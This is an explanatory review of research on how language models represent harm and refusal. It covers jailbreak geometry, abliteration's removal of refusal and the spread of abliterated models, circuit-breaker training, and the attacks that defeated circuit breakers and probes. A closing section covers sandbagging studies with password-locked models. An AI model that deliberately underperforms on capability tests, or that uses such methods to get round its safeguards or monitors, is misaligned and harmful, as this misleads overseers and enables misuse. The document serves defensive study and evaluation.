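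The two directions were closely aligned in the middle layers and nearly at right angles in the late ones. This may be another reason why Ball and colleagues, who studied middle layers of other models, did not see two signals.

The harm signal returned once the model began its reply. For the persona and rewording attacks, activations over the first 32 tokens of the reply resembled those of ordinary harmful text. The signal was weaker for the code attacks but still distinguished the replies to them from harmless replies. A defender who checks only the prompt would miss some attacks that are detectable at the start of the reply.

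Chua and colleagues built a defence on this result. They trained models so that harmful content, in the prompt and in the reply, activates both directions together. This is meant to force an attacker to suppress both. On two models, the average success rate of four existing attacks fell to a little over a fifth of its original level. The method is defined in terms of the two directions, so it depends on the explanation. The team did not test it against attacks designed to defeat it.

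Translation can cause either kind of failure. In some languages, signs of harm are present but fail to trigger refusal. Ifebi and colleagues also found that in some of the languages with the least training data, the accuracy of probes for harm fell to nearly chance level in the late layers. A monitor that relies on the harm signal would have little to detect there.

### Borderline requests and a third region

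The clustering claim also assumes that harmless requests stay apart from harmful ones even when the two resemble each other. Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, tested a related signal on three models. They used an intermediate layer to measure the model's uncertainty about the next token at each point in a prompt, then scored the prompt by how consistently that uncertainty rose or fell. They evaluated the score with AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. AUROC averaged 0.94 for a Llama and a Qwen model when the harmless prompts were ordinary. It fell to about 0.35 when the harmless prompts were written to resemble harmful ones, which means the harmless prompts usually scored as more suspicious than the harmful ones.

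This is a warning about how researchers choose harmless examples, but it does not refute the clustering claim. Nikolenko and colleagues measured trends in uncertainty, not positions in activation space, and did not check whether any model answered the harmful prompts. The *JailbreakLens* probes separated harmful requests from close harmless rewrites with about 99% accuracy in the later layers of Llama 2 7B, a result that wording alone is unlikely to explain.

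A jailbreak can also make a harmful request look unlike both harmful and harmless requests inside the model. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) measured how far prompts lay from the usual pattern, using Mahalanobis distance, which allows for how much ordinary prompts vary. The median distance was 2.7 for both harmless and harmful requests, but 7.1 for jailbreaks with adversarial suffixes.

The score *τ* can't show whether a jailbreak is far from both the harmless and harmful averages, because it only compares the two distances. Suppose each activation consisted of two numbers, with the harmless average at (0, 0) and the harmful average at (14, 0). A jailbreak at (5, 12) is 13 away from the harmless average and 15 away from the harmful one, so *τ* = 15 − 13 = 2. The positive score places it on the harmless side, although it is almost as far from the harmless average as the harmful average is. This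 helps a defender, because a monitor could flag the jailbreak as unusual without recognising it as harmful, though it might also flag unusual but innocent requests.

In *TERM*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied seven families of jailbreak in Llama 3.1 8B. The families occupied different regions in three-dimensional PCA plots, and some overlapped with harmless prompts, including harmless questions chosen because they sound dangerous. No single region held all the jailbreaks, which makes it hard to defend a model by marking one region as dangerous. The families could still have something in common, since the vectors that Ball and colleagues computed shared a component even though the jailbreak types formed separate clusters.

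### Why a plot of clusters does not establish a cause

A two-dimensional plot reduces several thousand numbers to two. PCA keeps the directions in which the prompts differ most, which may reflect their length or style and have little to do with refusal. Points that overlap in the plot can be far apart in the full space. If a plot showed only the first number in the example above, the jailbreak at (5, 12) would appear at 5, between the two groups, and the 12 that makes it unusual would not show. Dang and colleagues say they cannot tell from their own plots whether the model has a shared safety direction.

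Even exact distances in the full space would not show whether the movement causes the attack to succeed. A jailbreak usually adds a lot of text to a request, so the activation would move whether or not the movement helped the attack. The movement could also be a result of the attack's success. By the last token of the prompt, the model may already be on course to answer, perhaps because the attack worked in some other way, and its activation would then resemble that of a harmless request.

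Two further steps help. Researchers can compare requests on which a given jailbreak succeeded with requests on which it failed, and they can reverse the internal change to see whether the refusal returns. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, did both for role-play attacks in three families of models. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, and put both into the same role-play. Subtracting the average harmless activation from the average harmful one gave a contrast, *r* for the plain requests and *δ* for the role-play versions. They then calculated

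*ρ* = (*δ·r*) / (*r·r*)

which is 1 if the role-play leaves the contrast as strong as before along its original direction, and 0 if nothing is left of it there. When attacks succeeded, the contrast stayed strong at the tokens of the request but weakened at the tokens that introduce the reply. Where some requests had given way and others had not, it was weaker for those that had.

Reversing selected changes at those later tokens restored refusal, so the activations there affect whether the model refuses. The evidence that the lost contrast itself is responsible is less direct. Chowdhury and colleagues tested adding back only the missing contrast, but they used the same requests from which they had computed it, and they treat the test as exploratory. The edits they checked on new requests reversed the average effect of a whole piece of the role-play text, and that effect may include changes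 unrelated to harm.

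## What did people who remove safeguards gain from the refusal direction?

Arditi and colleagues published their explanation of refusal together with an attack, the weight edit now called abliteration. They estimated that the attack costs less than $5 in computing for a model with 70 billion parameters. Other people soon began editing models this way and sharing the results.

Abliteration depends only on the part of the explanation that identifies one working direction. It also requires the model's weights, so it doesn't help anyone get a harmful answer out of ChatGPT or Claude. Everyone who downloads an abliterated copy of an open-weight model gets a version that rarely refuses.

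### How far abliteration has spread

Most people who share open-weight models use Hugging Face, a website that hosts more than two million of them. In May 2026 it listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024, according to *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report. The report also cites researchers at NCITE, a US counterterrorism research centre, who found that abliterated models now outnumber models whose safeguards people removed in other ways.

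Other counts cover different sets of models. The journalist Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026) gives a figure based on several tags. Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) and 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) include models modified by any method.

| Count | What it covers | Data up to | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | Repositories labelled with terms that suggest missing safeguards | September 2025 | 8,608 |
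| 10a Labs | Repositories linked to the removal of safeguards, including copies | March 2026 | 12,360 |
| Michigan Public | Models listed as abliterated | May 2026 | over 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker | Models tagged as abliterated or with similar terms | July 2026 | over 6,500 |

The larger totals overstate the number of distinct models. Only 3,471 of the repositories that 10a Labs found hold an original modified model, and most of the rest hold compressed copies. 10a Labs used a language model to sort the repositories and did not check the results by hand. Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay", which may have picked up models built for fiction.

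The growth in modified models is easier to establish than the total number. 10a Labs found about 89 new modified models a month from January 2024 to October 2025, and about 338 a month over the following four and a half months. The rate rose when a developer released a free tool that automates abliteration. Before that, people had to know enough about a model's internals to write code for abliteration. The tool produced 54% of new modified models in early 2026. If that share held for the whole four and a half months, the tool produced roughly 180 models a month. Total output rose by about 250 a month, so the tool can account for at most about three-quarters of the increase, and for less if some of its users would otherwise have used another method.

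The tool also brought in more people. The number of accounts that had published modified models rose from roughly 640 to over 1,055. About half of the tool's users published more than one model, compared with a quarter to a third of those who used fine-tuning (training a model further on chosen examples). One account modified models from 72 different families in 79 days.

The 2024 paper's effect before the tool existed is harder to determine. Sokhansanj found the strongest growth in the second half of 2024, just after the paper came out. But growth had already picked up in 2023, and the jumps tend to follow releases of major open-weight models, which give people something new to modify.

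Deleting a modified model after it has been made public does little to stop it spreading. Other people repackage each original 2.4 times on average, usually in a compressed form that runs on a home computer, and post the copies under different accounts and on other sites. 10a Labs studied one account that had published 936 such copies. The account later disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs reports that copies of its models continued to circulate. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that developers who release a model's weights can never again withdraw the model or repair its safeguards.

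Downloads suggest wide interest, but they are a poor measure of how many people use the models, because someone who runs a model on rented computers may download it again for each new machine. In July 2026 the security company ThreatDown reported 22 million downloads in 30 days for more than 6,000 models that their publishers had labelled as free of guardrails. Sokhansanj had counted 43.1 million downloads in total up to September 2025, not much more than the 38.4 million for a single popular Qwen model.

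### What the modified models answer

Sokhansanj also tested 20 modified and 5 unmodified models on 50 harmful requests, nearly all without a jailbreak. The modified models complied fully or partly with 80.0% of requests on average, and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. GPT-5 graded the answers. In a sample of 300, its verdict on whether the model had complied matched Sokhansanj's own 99.7% of the time.

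With only five unmodified models, one can shift the average a lot. A DeepSeek model complied with 39% of the requests, while the other four averaged about 14%. The modified models had also lost their safeguards in different ways, some through both abliteration and fine-tuning. The gap between 19.2% and 80.0% therefore shows the effect of removing safeguards in general, not of abliteration alone.

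Larger modified models were not consistently more compliant than smaller ones, and some with 14 billion parameters were as compliant as others with 70 billion. About 3% of the modified models' answers were errors or nonsense, while the unmodified models produced none. The modifications therefore did some damage to the models but left them usable.

A model that complies may still give a bad answer, because removing refusal doesn't add any knowledge. According to 10a Labs, 41% of the modified models have between 3 and 8 billion parameters. Models of this size can run on a home computer, but they contain far less knowledge than the leading models.

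### Misuse observed and misuse feared

Some people have legitimate reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse. Security researchers need to study attacks, and police may want to simulate a terrorist plot. The developer of the automated tool told NPR that a handful of large companies should not decide what everyone else may ask. People also misuse these models, but the evidence of misuse is uneven.

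The best evidence of criminal use comes from *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), which identified 11,598 models without safeguards on Hugging Face. A search for services built on these models found 52 web applications, 229 open-source programs and 32 listings on three underground forums. The services offered malicious code, help with hacking, and erotic role-play, some of it involving children. One reportedly had over 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month. On the forums, experienced members taught newcomers to build cheap substitutes for commercial criminal chatbots.

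These figures don't measure the effect of abliteration. Lin and colleagues describe it as one of several ways to make such a model, and they also count models that never had safeguards, including the original Mistral 7B, which has more than 19 million downloads.

10a Labs found 1,643 programs on the code-sharing site GitHub that use modified models, and classed 411 of them, or 25%, as openly malicious. The rest could be used for good or bad purposes. People were publishing about 30 such programs a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began in mid-2025, before the automated tool came out, when modified models were becoming much easier to install. Ease of use therefore seems to have mattered more to the people writing these programs than the supply of modified models. A malicious program in a public repository is evidence of someone's intention, but it doesn't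 show that anyone used the program or was harmed by it.

Evidence about individual users is mostly anecdotal. Michigan Public mentions a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have asked an "uncensored" AI about explosives. It also mentions a member of a cybercrime forum who recommended the automated tool to someone planning scam calls. Neither case includes evidence of an attack or a victim.

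The effect of abliteration on terrorism is also hard to isolate. By July 2026, one incident tracker had recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which an AI system gave practical help, with more than 70 deaths linked to them. Those cases involve at least 11 AI tools, and they can't be attributed to abliteration without knowing which models had lost their safeguards. Ordinary chatbots have also helped people plan violence. In a pilot test that year, 27 models received requests of the kind a terrorist might make. The two models whose safeguards had been deliberately removed complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. But about a third of the answers across all 27 models gave real assistance, even though the other 25 still had their safeguards.

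The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that little harm has occurred, because people run these models on their own computers, where no one else can see what they ask.

Much of the public alarm is about harm that hasn't happened yet. In April 2026 NCITE demonstrated abliterated models to members of the US House of Representatives. Andy Ogles, one of the members, warned afterwards that people could use such software to build weapons of mass destruction. Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, worries more about the models encouraging violence. Some abliterated models respond cheerfully to violent plans, which he thinks could push an isolated person further towards carrying them out.

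### What fine-tuning already allowed

People could remove refusal from models before anyone had identified the refusal direction. Sokhansanj describes one team that spent under $200 fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model to remove most of its safeguards. Another team needed only 100 examples and about an hour on a consumer graphics card to make Llama 2 comply with nearly every harmful request it had refused. For all 13 models that Arditi and colleagues studied, a version without any safety training was also publicly available.

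Abliteration made removing safeguards cheaper and easier, but it was already possible. The cost fell from about $200 to about $5, though $200 would hardly have stopped a criminal group. The saving in effort probably matters more. Fine-tuning a model to comply requires examples of harmful requests with harmful answers, while abliteration needs only the requests. It also avoids training, which takes more memory than running the model and involves settings that a beginner can easily get wrong.

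Abliteration seems to have been easier to repeat than fine-tuning, even before anyone automated it. According to figures from 10a Labs, people who fine-tuned models on data with the refusals removed published an average of 2.1 models each. People who did abliteration with an older toolkit, which required them to write code, published 3.5, and users of the automated tool published 4.6. However, people who could use the older toolkit may have been more skilled or more committed to begin with, which could explain some of the difference.

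Someone might also have built an equally convenient tool for fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues found that people had already written scripts to automate making models without safeguards. But abliteration is easier to automate because the user has less data to collect and fewer choices to make. That simplicity came from the explanation, and the tool made it available to people who had never read the paper.

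Most users of these models download one that someone else has modified, which takes the same skill whichever method that person used. Abliteration gave these users more models to choose from, because one person can now modify dozens in the time that a few used to take. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, says that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that offering modified models to everyone is different.

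Others would probably have found the edit before long if Arditi and colleagues had not published it. Many researchers already expected concepts to correspond to single directions. Arditi and colleagues cite an earlier attack that got past refusal by adding directions to a model's activations as it ran, and a permanent change to the weights is a fairly short step from that. Publication may have brought abliteration forward by only months.

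### The risk judgement of 2024

Arditi and colleagues accepted that their method "marginally lowers the bar" for jailbreaking open-weight models, but did not think it substantially changed the risk of releasing them. They argued that people could already remove safeguards by fine-tuning, and that the models of the time posed a relatively low risk of misuse. They expected the risk of misuse to grow as models improved, perhaps in the near future.

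The researcher who supervised the project later expanded on the first point, arguing that anyone who really wanted a model without safeguards would have fine-tuned one. Since people can share open-weight models, one such person could supply everyone else. If so, a cheaper method should make almost no difference.

In the same comment, the supervisor admitted that far more people had taken up abliteration than the team had expected. This was probably because it was easier and cheaper than fine-tuning and because others wrote good tutorials and software for it. The supervisor still believed that open-weight models without safeguards would have been available anyway, and that the paper had more effect on research than on misuse.

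The evidence since then supports most of this. Models without safeguards were common before abliteration, and nobody has documented a kind of misuse that only abliteration made possible. But the argument that one person is enough holds only if someone takes the trouble to modify each model that matters. With fine-tuning, that was likely for a popular model and less certain for an obscure or very new one. The fact that one account covered 72 model families in 79 days suggests that people now modify even these models quickly. The 2024 judgement was about right on whether people could get a model without safeguards, but it underestimated how many such models would be available.

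The argument that the stakes are low no longer holds. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (August 2026) described GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It scored 84.5% on a test of finding known security flaws, higher than two leading American closed models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Z.ai at first gave access only to selected security partners, but by October modified versions were on Hugging Face.

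Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 in September. The model produced working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, it complied with every harmful request once the researchers had removed its safeguards. The maker of one abliterated version claims it refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests.

Hugging Face prohibits models designed to break into systems or write malicious code, but the rule doesn't clearly cover models that merely lack safeguards. In early October the company took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its maker had advertised for cyberattacks. Others with similar descriptions were still available in November, and the company did not tell Stokel-Walker why it had removed only that one.

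Arditi told Stokel-Walker, "I honestly feel a bit torn". Most of the new danger comes from the release of weights for models as capable as GLM-5.3, whose safeguards people could presumably also remove by fine-tuning. But abliteration has made removing safeguards so routine that a developer who releases a capable model should now expect modified copies soon afterwards.

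## How do circuit breakers work, and have they lasted?

The refusal direction gave attackers an easy way to edit a model, but defenders have also built methods that act on activations. The best known is the circuit breaker, a kind of training that makes a model's internal processing break down when it starts to produce harmful output. Arditi and colleagues first described the refusal direction in a blog post in April 2024. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) followed in June, shortly before the full paper on the refusal direction. Circuit breakers came from a separate line of work and were not a response to that discovery.

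The method grew out of two earlier ones. In 2023 several of the same researchers introduced representation engineering, which compares contrasting examples to find directions in a model's activations, then uses those directions to monitor or control the model. Some of them corresponded to refusal. The other, RMU, is a method for making a model unlearn hazardous knowledge. It trains the model to move its activations on hazardous text towards a fixed random direction, where they are of little use for answering questions. Zou and colleagues extended this idea from hazardous knowledge to harmful output in general.

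Circuit breakers act on whole activations, whichever components produced them. Despite the name, the method does not involve locating a circuit. "Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers" mentions an earlier attempt to find and remove the components behind harmful output, and judges that approach insufficient.

### The argument that the attack doesn't matter

Refusal training teaches a model to begin its reply with a refusal. If an attack gets the model past that point, little else prevents it from writing the harmful text, because it is still able to. Developers can also train a model on examples of attacks, but this tends to help only against similar attacks.

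Zou and colleagues instead proposed disrupting the model while it writes harmful text. They argued that the activations a model uses to write, say, instructions for a weapon are the same whichever attack was used. If so, a defender needs good examples of harmful output but doesn't have to anticipate any attacks, which is why they called the defence "attack-agnostic". They also pointed out that a model writes its answer one token at a time, so an attack has to keep working for the whole answer, while the defence needs to disrupt the model only once.

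The modest explanation behind circuit breakers rests on the assumption that harmful text comes with recognisable activations regardless of what preceded it. It does not cover why jailbreaks succeed. Chua and colleagues later found that the signal of harm often returns once a model begins its reply, which gives the assumption some support.

### Representation rerouting step by step

The main circuit-breaker method, representation rerouting, uses two collections of text. The circuit breaker set contains harmful requests with harmful answers. A language model without safeguards wrote them, and the team removed any that closely resembled the requests in HarmBench, the benchmark they planned to use for testing. The retain set contains text on which the model should behave as before, including ordinary conversations and harmless questions that sound dangerous.

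Llama 3 needed extra care because it already refused most harmful requests. The team added examples of correct refusals to the retain set, which weakened the protection somewhat but preserved more of the model's abilities. They also put harmful answers into the circuit breaker set without the requests, because a request might have triggered a refusal and they wanted to capture what happens inside the model when refusal has already failed.

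Training starts from two copies of the model. One copy stays frozen. The other has adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that training can adjust while it leaves the original weights alone. Both copies read the same text, and the method compares their activations at layers 10 and 20. For a piece of harmful text, let *h* be the frozen copy's activation and *h′* the activation of the copy in training. The rerouting loss is

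*L*ᵣₑᵣₒᵤₜₑ = max(0, (*h·h′*) / (‖*h*‖ ‖*h′*‖))

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two activations. Training adjusts the adapters to lower the loss, which turns *h′* away from *h* until the two are at right angles. The loss is cut off at zero, so turning *h′* further doesn't reduce it.

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and the frozen copy's activation on a harmful text is *h* = (4, 3), which has length 5. The table shows the loss for several activations the other copy might have.

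| *h′* | *h·h′* | Cosine similarity | Rerouting loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 25 | 1 | 1 |
| (5, 0) | 20 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| (3, −4) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (6, −8) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, −5) | −15 | −0.6 | 0 |

Before training, the two copies of the model are identical, so the loss is 1. It falls to zero when the trained copy's activation is (3, −4). Cosine similarity ignores length, so the loss is also zero at (6, −8), which points the same way but is twice as long. The loss doesn't control the length of the activations, and they often became much longer once the circuit breaker had acted.

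If this were the only loss, training could reroute everything, including the activations on harmless text. The retain loss prevents that. For text from the retain set it is the distance between the two activations:

*L*ᵣₑₜₐᵢₙ = ‖*h* − *h′*‖

The retain loss depends on an activation's length as well as its direction. If the frozen copy's activation on a harmless text is (2, 1) and the other copy's is (2, 3), the loss is 2. If the other copy's activation were (4, 2), it would point in the same direction as the frozen copy's, but the loss would still be about 2.2.

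The two losses are combined with weights that change during training. At step *t* out of *T*, the total is

*L* = *α*(1 − *t*/2*T*) *L*ᵣₑᵣₒᵤₜₑ + *α*(*t*/2*T*) *L*ᵣₑₜₐᵢₙ

where *α* is a constant, which the team set to 10 for Llama 3. The weights on the rerouting and retain losses therefore start at about 10 and 0, reach 7.5 and 2.5 halfway through, and finish at 5 and 5. Take a model with a rerouting loss of 0.8 and a retain loss of 2. Its total loss would be 8 at the start, 11 halfway through and 14 at the end. The rerouting part falls from 8 to 4 over that time, while the retain part rises from 0 to 10. Training first concentrates on breaking the harmful activations, then increasingly on keeping the harmless ones intact. The whole process took 150 steps, or about 20 minutes on one high-end graphics processor.

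The rerouting loss specifies where activations should not be, without setting a destination for them. Zou and colleagues also tried the loss from RMU, which does set a destination, but training failed to converge. They mention sending harmful activations to a refusal direction, so that the model would refuse politely, as a possibility for future work. The current method does not use a refusal direction, so they could have formulated it the same way even if nobody had ever found one.

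Circuit-breaker training steers a model away from harmful output without specifying what it should produce instead, so the model tends to produce nonsense. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) sent five harmful requests directly to a circuit-broken Llama 3. It refused four of them in ordinary language, so its refusal training was still working. Its reply to the fifth, a request to promote self-harm, began with a few broken phrases and turned into a long run of repeated symbols.

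Zou and colleagues also checked that the training had the intended effect inside the model. They gave both copies of Llama 3 the opening words of a harmful answer and compared the activations. The activations still matched at layer 5, but their cosine similarity changed sharply from layer 10 onwards, where the training had acted. This happened while the models were still processing the supplied words, so the circuit breaker had acted before the model generated anything.

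### The results from 2024

The team tested the models on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests and attacks. The average attack success rate covers ten conditions (the plain requests and nine attacks). For comparison, the team included a version of Mistral 7B that HarmBench's developers had trained on examples of one type of attack. Several of those developers also worked on circuit breakers.

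| | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B, circuit-broken | Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B, circuit-broken | Mistral 7B, trained on attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attack success | 38.1% | 3.8% | 76.7% | 9.8% | 31.7% |
| Success of plain harmful requests | 12.4% | 1.2% | 57.8% | 4.9% | 16.5% |
| Refusal of ordinary requests | 2.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 3.4% | 10.6% |
| Conversation score (MT-Bench) | 8.05 | 8.00 | 7.60 | 7.53 | 6.00 |
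| Knowledge and reasoning score | 68.8 | 68.3 | 65.4 | 65.4 | 61.2 |

Training on attacks worked well against the type of attack in the training data, cutting its success rate from 88.7% to 7.8%, compared with 11.2% for circuit breakers. But it helped much less against most other types and did more damage to the model's abilities than circuit breakers, which reduced the success rate of every attack tested.

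Three of the nine attacks interfere with the model's activations, its numerical inputs or the start of its reply. They account for two-thirds of Llama 3's average attack success rate before circuit breakers were added. Without these three, the average would have fallen from 17.8% to 2.4%. That proportional drop is nearly as large as the one with all the attacks included, but an attacker limited to writing prompts already succeeded less often before circuit breakers were added.

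One of these three attacks pushes the activations along a direction linked to refusal, much as Arditi and colleagues did. It succeeded on 91.2% of requests to the original Llama 3 and 8.7% to the circuit-broken version. One would expect this drop from the design, because an attacker who suppresses refusal still has to get a coherent harmful answer out of the model, and the training has made that difficult.

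The claim that the method barely reduces capability needs two qualifications. First, circuit-broken Llama 3 refused 31 of 500 ordinary, non-toxic requests (6.2%), compared with 11 for the original model. The increase is small in absolute terms but close to a tripling, and neither of the two capability scores would show it. Second, the conversation score is in some doubt. *AnchorRep* (2026) found that the team's released copy of circuit-broken Llama 3 scored 7.20 on MT-Bench, well above the original model's 6.44, which is odd for a safety measure. A copy retrained from the published recipe scored 0.18 points below the original. These tests used a different grader from the 2024 ones, so only the differences are comparable. The 0.18-point loss is modest, but it is more than three times the 0.05 reported in 2024.

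The method also worked on other kinds of system. When the team applied it to a model that accepts images and attacked the model with altered pictures, the attack's success rate fell from 91.0% to 14.3%, although nobody had found a way to make plain image classifiers resist such pictures without a steep loss of accuracy. In a test where a model could use software tools and the attacker had forced it to begin a harmful tool call, compliance fell from 82% to 14%.

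Protection varied more with the subject of a request than with the type of attack. When Zou and colleagues trained separate models on six categories of harm, each did best on its own category and less well on dissimilar ones. Broad categories, such as illegal activities, gave wider protection than narrow ones, such as cybercrime. These results suggest that defenders still have to cover many kinds of harm, even if they can ignore differences between attacks.

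These results came from attacks that were not used in training. But the team chose the training settings by testing candidates on ready-made attacks from another part of HarmBench, and the final test also used general-purpose attacks. Some of those attacks optimised their inputs against the protected model itself, which made the test harder than a purely static one. The test still did not show how the models would do against an attacker who specifically targeted circuit breakers.

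### Reading the activations instead of changing them

If harmful text has recognisable activations, a developer could monitor for them without changing the model. Zou and colleagues tried this with harmfulness probes, trained on the same two sets of text. A probe checked each token of the reply, and if it flagged any as harmful, the system replaced the reply with a refusal. The team set the threshold so that the probes blocked about as many ordinary requests as circuit breakers did.

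They tried a linear probe, which looks for a single direction, and a small neural network. The averages below cover five conditions, so they differ from the earlier averages.

| Average attack success | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.6% | 80.6% |
| With a linear probe | 9.0% | 19.0% |
| With a neural-network probe | 6.8% | 14.3% |
| With circuit breakers | 3.1% | 11.2% |

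The probes provided most of the protection without changing the model. On Mistral, the neural-network probe did better than circuit breakers against two of the attacks. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from contrasting harmful with harmless text and checking throughout the reply, and that rerouting adds a smaller amount.

But the comparison is not quite even, because the attackers in this test did not know about the probes and did not try to evade them. The team warns that attackers can often defeat a probe once they target it, and some researchers have since produced activations that evade monitors. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can also run it without the probe, whereas circuit breakers are part of the weights. A company that keeps its weights private can use either or both. A probe could even detect the unusual activations of a tripped circuit breaker, so that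 the user would see a polite message instead of nonsense.

### Attackers who only write prompts

A defence for a closed model needs to hold against people who send it text. Zou and colleagues had concentrated on single requests. The most direct challenge came from Bullwinkel and colleagues, who tested an automated attack that spreads a harmful goal over several turns of conversation. Across ten goals, the attack succeeded in 54.2% of attempts on circuit-broken Llama 3 and 64.2% on the original. With circuit breakers, the success rate fell by 48 percentage points for one goal and rose by about 10 for another, though some of this variation is chance, since each goal had only about 20 attempts. Another language model graded the attempts, and the team found that its grades did not always match their definition of success.

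Their analysis of why the attack worked bears on the argument behind circuit breakers. They trained a classifier to tell activations on harmful replies from activations on harmless ones. On single requests and replies, it was 99.9% accurate for the circuit-broken model. They then took five successful attack conversations, which they had carried out by hand and checked, kept the final harmful reply word for word, and varied how much of the preceding conversation the model could read. The classifier usually labelled less of the reply as harmful when the model could read more of the conversation. It labelled much more of the reply as harmful when they replaced the conversation with a direct request for the same thing.

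The same words therefore produced different activations depending on the conversation that led to them. This contradicts the claim that the activations behind a harmful output don't depend on the attack. The circuit breaker had been trained on harmful replies that followed a single request or no request at all, and the activations in these conversations were different. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that their classifier may have picked up some other difference between conversations and single requests, not harmfulness as such. This makes little difference to the defence, because it too depends on a resemblance to its training examples.

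Defenders could also use the explanation of this attack. It suggests adding harmful conversations to the circuit breaker set, or training the model on replies together with the messages that led up to them. But a developer who knew only that the attack worked might have tried the same thing, and either way the fix would again cover only the kinds of conversation that somebody had thought to include.

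Nasr and colleagues ran the most thorough test of this kind, a study of twelve defences. Against circuit breakers, an automated attack succeeded on 100% of the HarmBench requests. It improved its prompts by trial and error, based on the model's responses, so it needed no explanation of the model's internals.

Of the other eleven defences, three add protective instructions to the prompt, two train a model to ignore instructions hidden in the text it reads for a user, four are separate filters that classify text as safe or unsafe, and two rely on a test whose details the attacker is not supposed to know. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues picked whichever of their attacks they thought most likely to succeed. One of the filters was the hardest to beat, but the attack on it still succeeded 71% of the time. On the tasks where the team compared an automated search with human contestants, the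 search succeeded 69% of the time, and the contestants, who numbered more than 500, did better as a group.

Circuit breakers were the only one of the twelve defences that acts on a model's activations, so the study is a poor guide to whether such defences generally do better or worse than others. It does show that the same general approach defeated circuit breakers and the rest. The attackers did not need to know what representation rerouting does to an activation, although the defenders needed access to the activations to build it.

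The 100% figure also doesn't measure how hard the attack was. Nasr and colleagues allowed themselves plenty of computing power and state that they wanted to find out whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it took. A defence that a determined attacker with a large budget can break may still stop people who paste in a prompt they found online, and the 2024 results suggest that circuit breakers stop many of them.

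### Did circuit breakers train on known attacks?

Nasr and colleagues classify circuit breakers, along with the two defences against hidden instructions, as training against existing attacks. They write that all three generate adversarial examples and train on them. They conclude that such defences repeat an old mistake from image classification, where training on a fixed set of attacks failed to protect against new ones.

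This does not fairly describe how circuit breakers learn. The training data consist of harmful requests and harmful answers, not prompts designed to get past a safeguard. Zou and colleagues presented the method as an alternative to training on attacks, and their comparison with the attack-trained Mistral model shows a real difference in how well the two approaches generalised to unfamiliar attacks. The team used known attacks only when choosing the training settings. That could have favoured settings that work against those attacks, but it would influence the model much less than training on the attacks.

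The criticism does apply in another form. Circuit breakers learn from a fixed set of harmful texts, and their training doesn't search for inputs that would produce harmful text without tripping them. Such a search might have found the multi-turn conversations, for example. Generating new attacks throughout training worked for image classifiers, but representation rerouting has no similar step.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), from the research group EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, combined circuit breakers with latent adversarial training, which repeatedly alters a model's activations to bring out the unwanted behaviour and trains the model to behave well anyway. In most tests the combination performed about as well as circuit breakers alone, but it tended to resist some prompt-based attacks more strongly. The gain was modest, although the history of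 image classifiers would have suggested that adversarial training was important.

Circuit breakers failed the test however we classify them, but the classification affects what we should learn from the failure. Because they mostly weren't trained on known attacks, their failure is evidence against the idea that a defender who targets harmful output can stop worrying about how attackers reach it. If they had been, it would only be another case of the familiar mistake of training on known attacks.

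### Attackers who have the weights

*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, July 2024) reported a 100% success rate against both circuit-broken models. It used a stronger version of an attack for which the original paper had reported success rates of 15.7% and 9.6%. The attack alters the numbers that a model computes from a prompt, which users of a closed model cannot do.

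This result corrects the original figures but is little help in comparing circuit breakers with other defences, because the same attack also had a 100% success rate on three ordinary models without circuit breakers. Schwinn and Geisler note that unrestricted attacks of this kind should in principle always succeed, and they recommend them as a sanity check. On that view, the low success rates in the 2024 paper were a sign that the attack was too weak, and should have prompted a harder test.

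The strongest evidence in favour of circuit breakers comes from research on sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities. To study this, researchers build locked models, which they fine-tune to answer questions correctly only when a password appears in the prompt. The models still have the ability, and researchers look for ways to bring it out without the password. The people trying to get past the lock are safety auditors rather than attackers, but they face a similar technical question to the one about jailbreaks, which is how firmly training can hold back something a model is able to do.

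In August 2026, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, tested a fixed edit, one that makes the same change to a model's activations for every question. They measured recovery as

*R* = (accuracy after the edit − locked accuracy) / (accuracy with the password − locked accuracy)

so that 0% means the edit achieved nothing and 100% means it brought back the full ability. On eleven ordinary locked models, the edit recovered between 94% and 101%, about as much as fine-tuning did. The team then applied representation rerouting on top of the lock in a small Qwen model. The edit now recovered −11%, meaning that the model did slightly worse than if they had left it alone. Fine-tuning recovered 19% at most.

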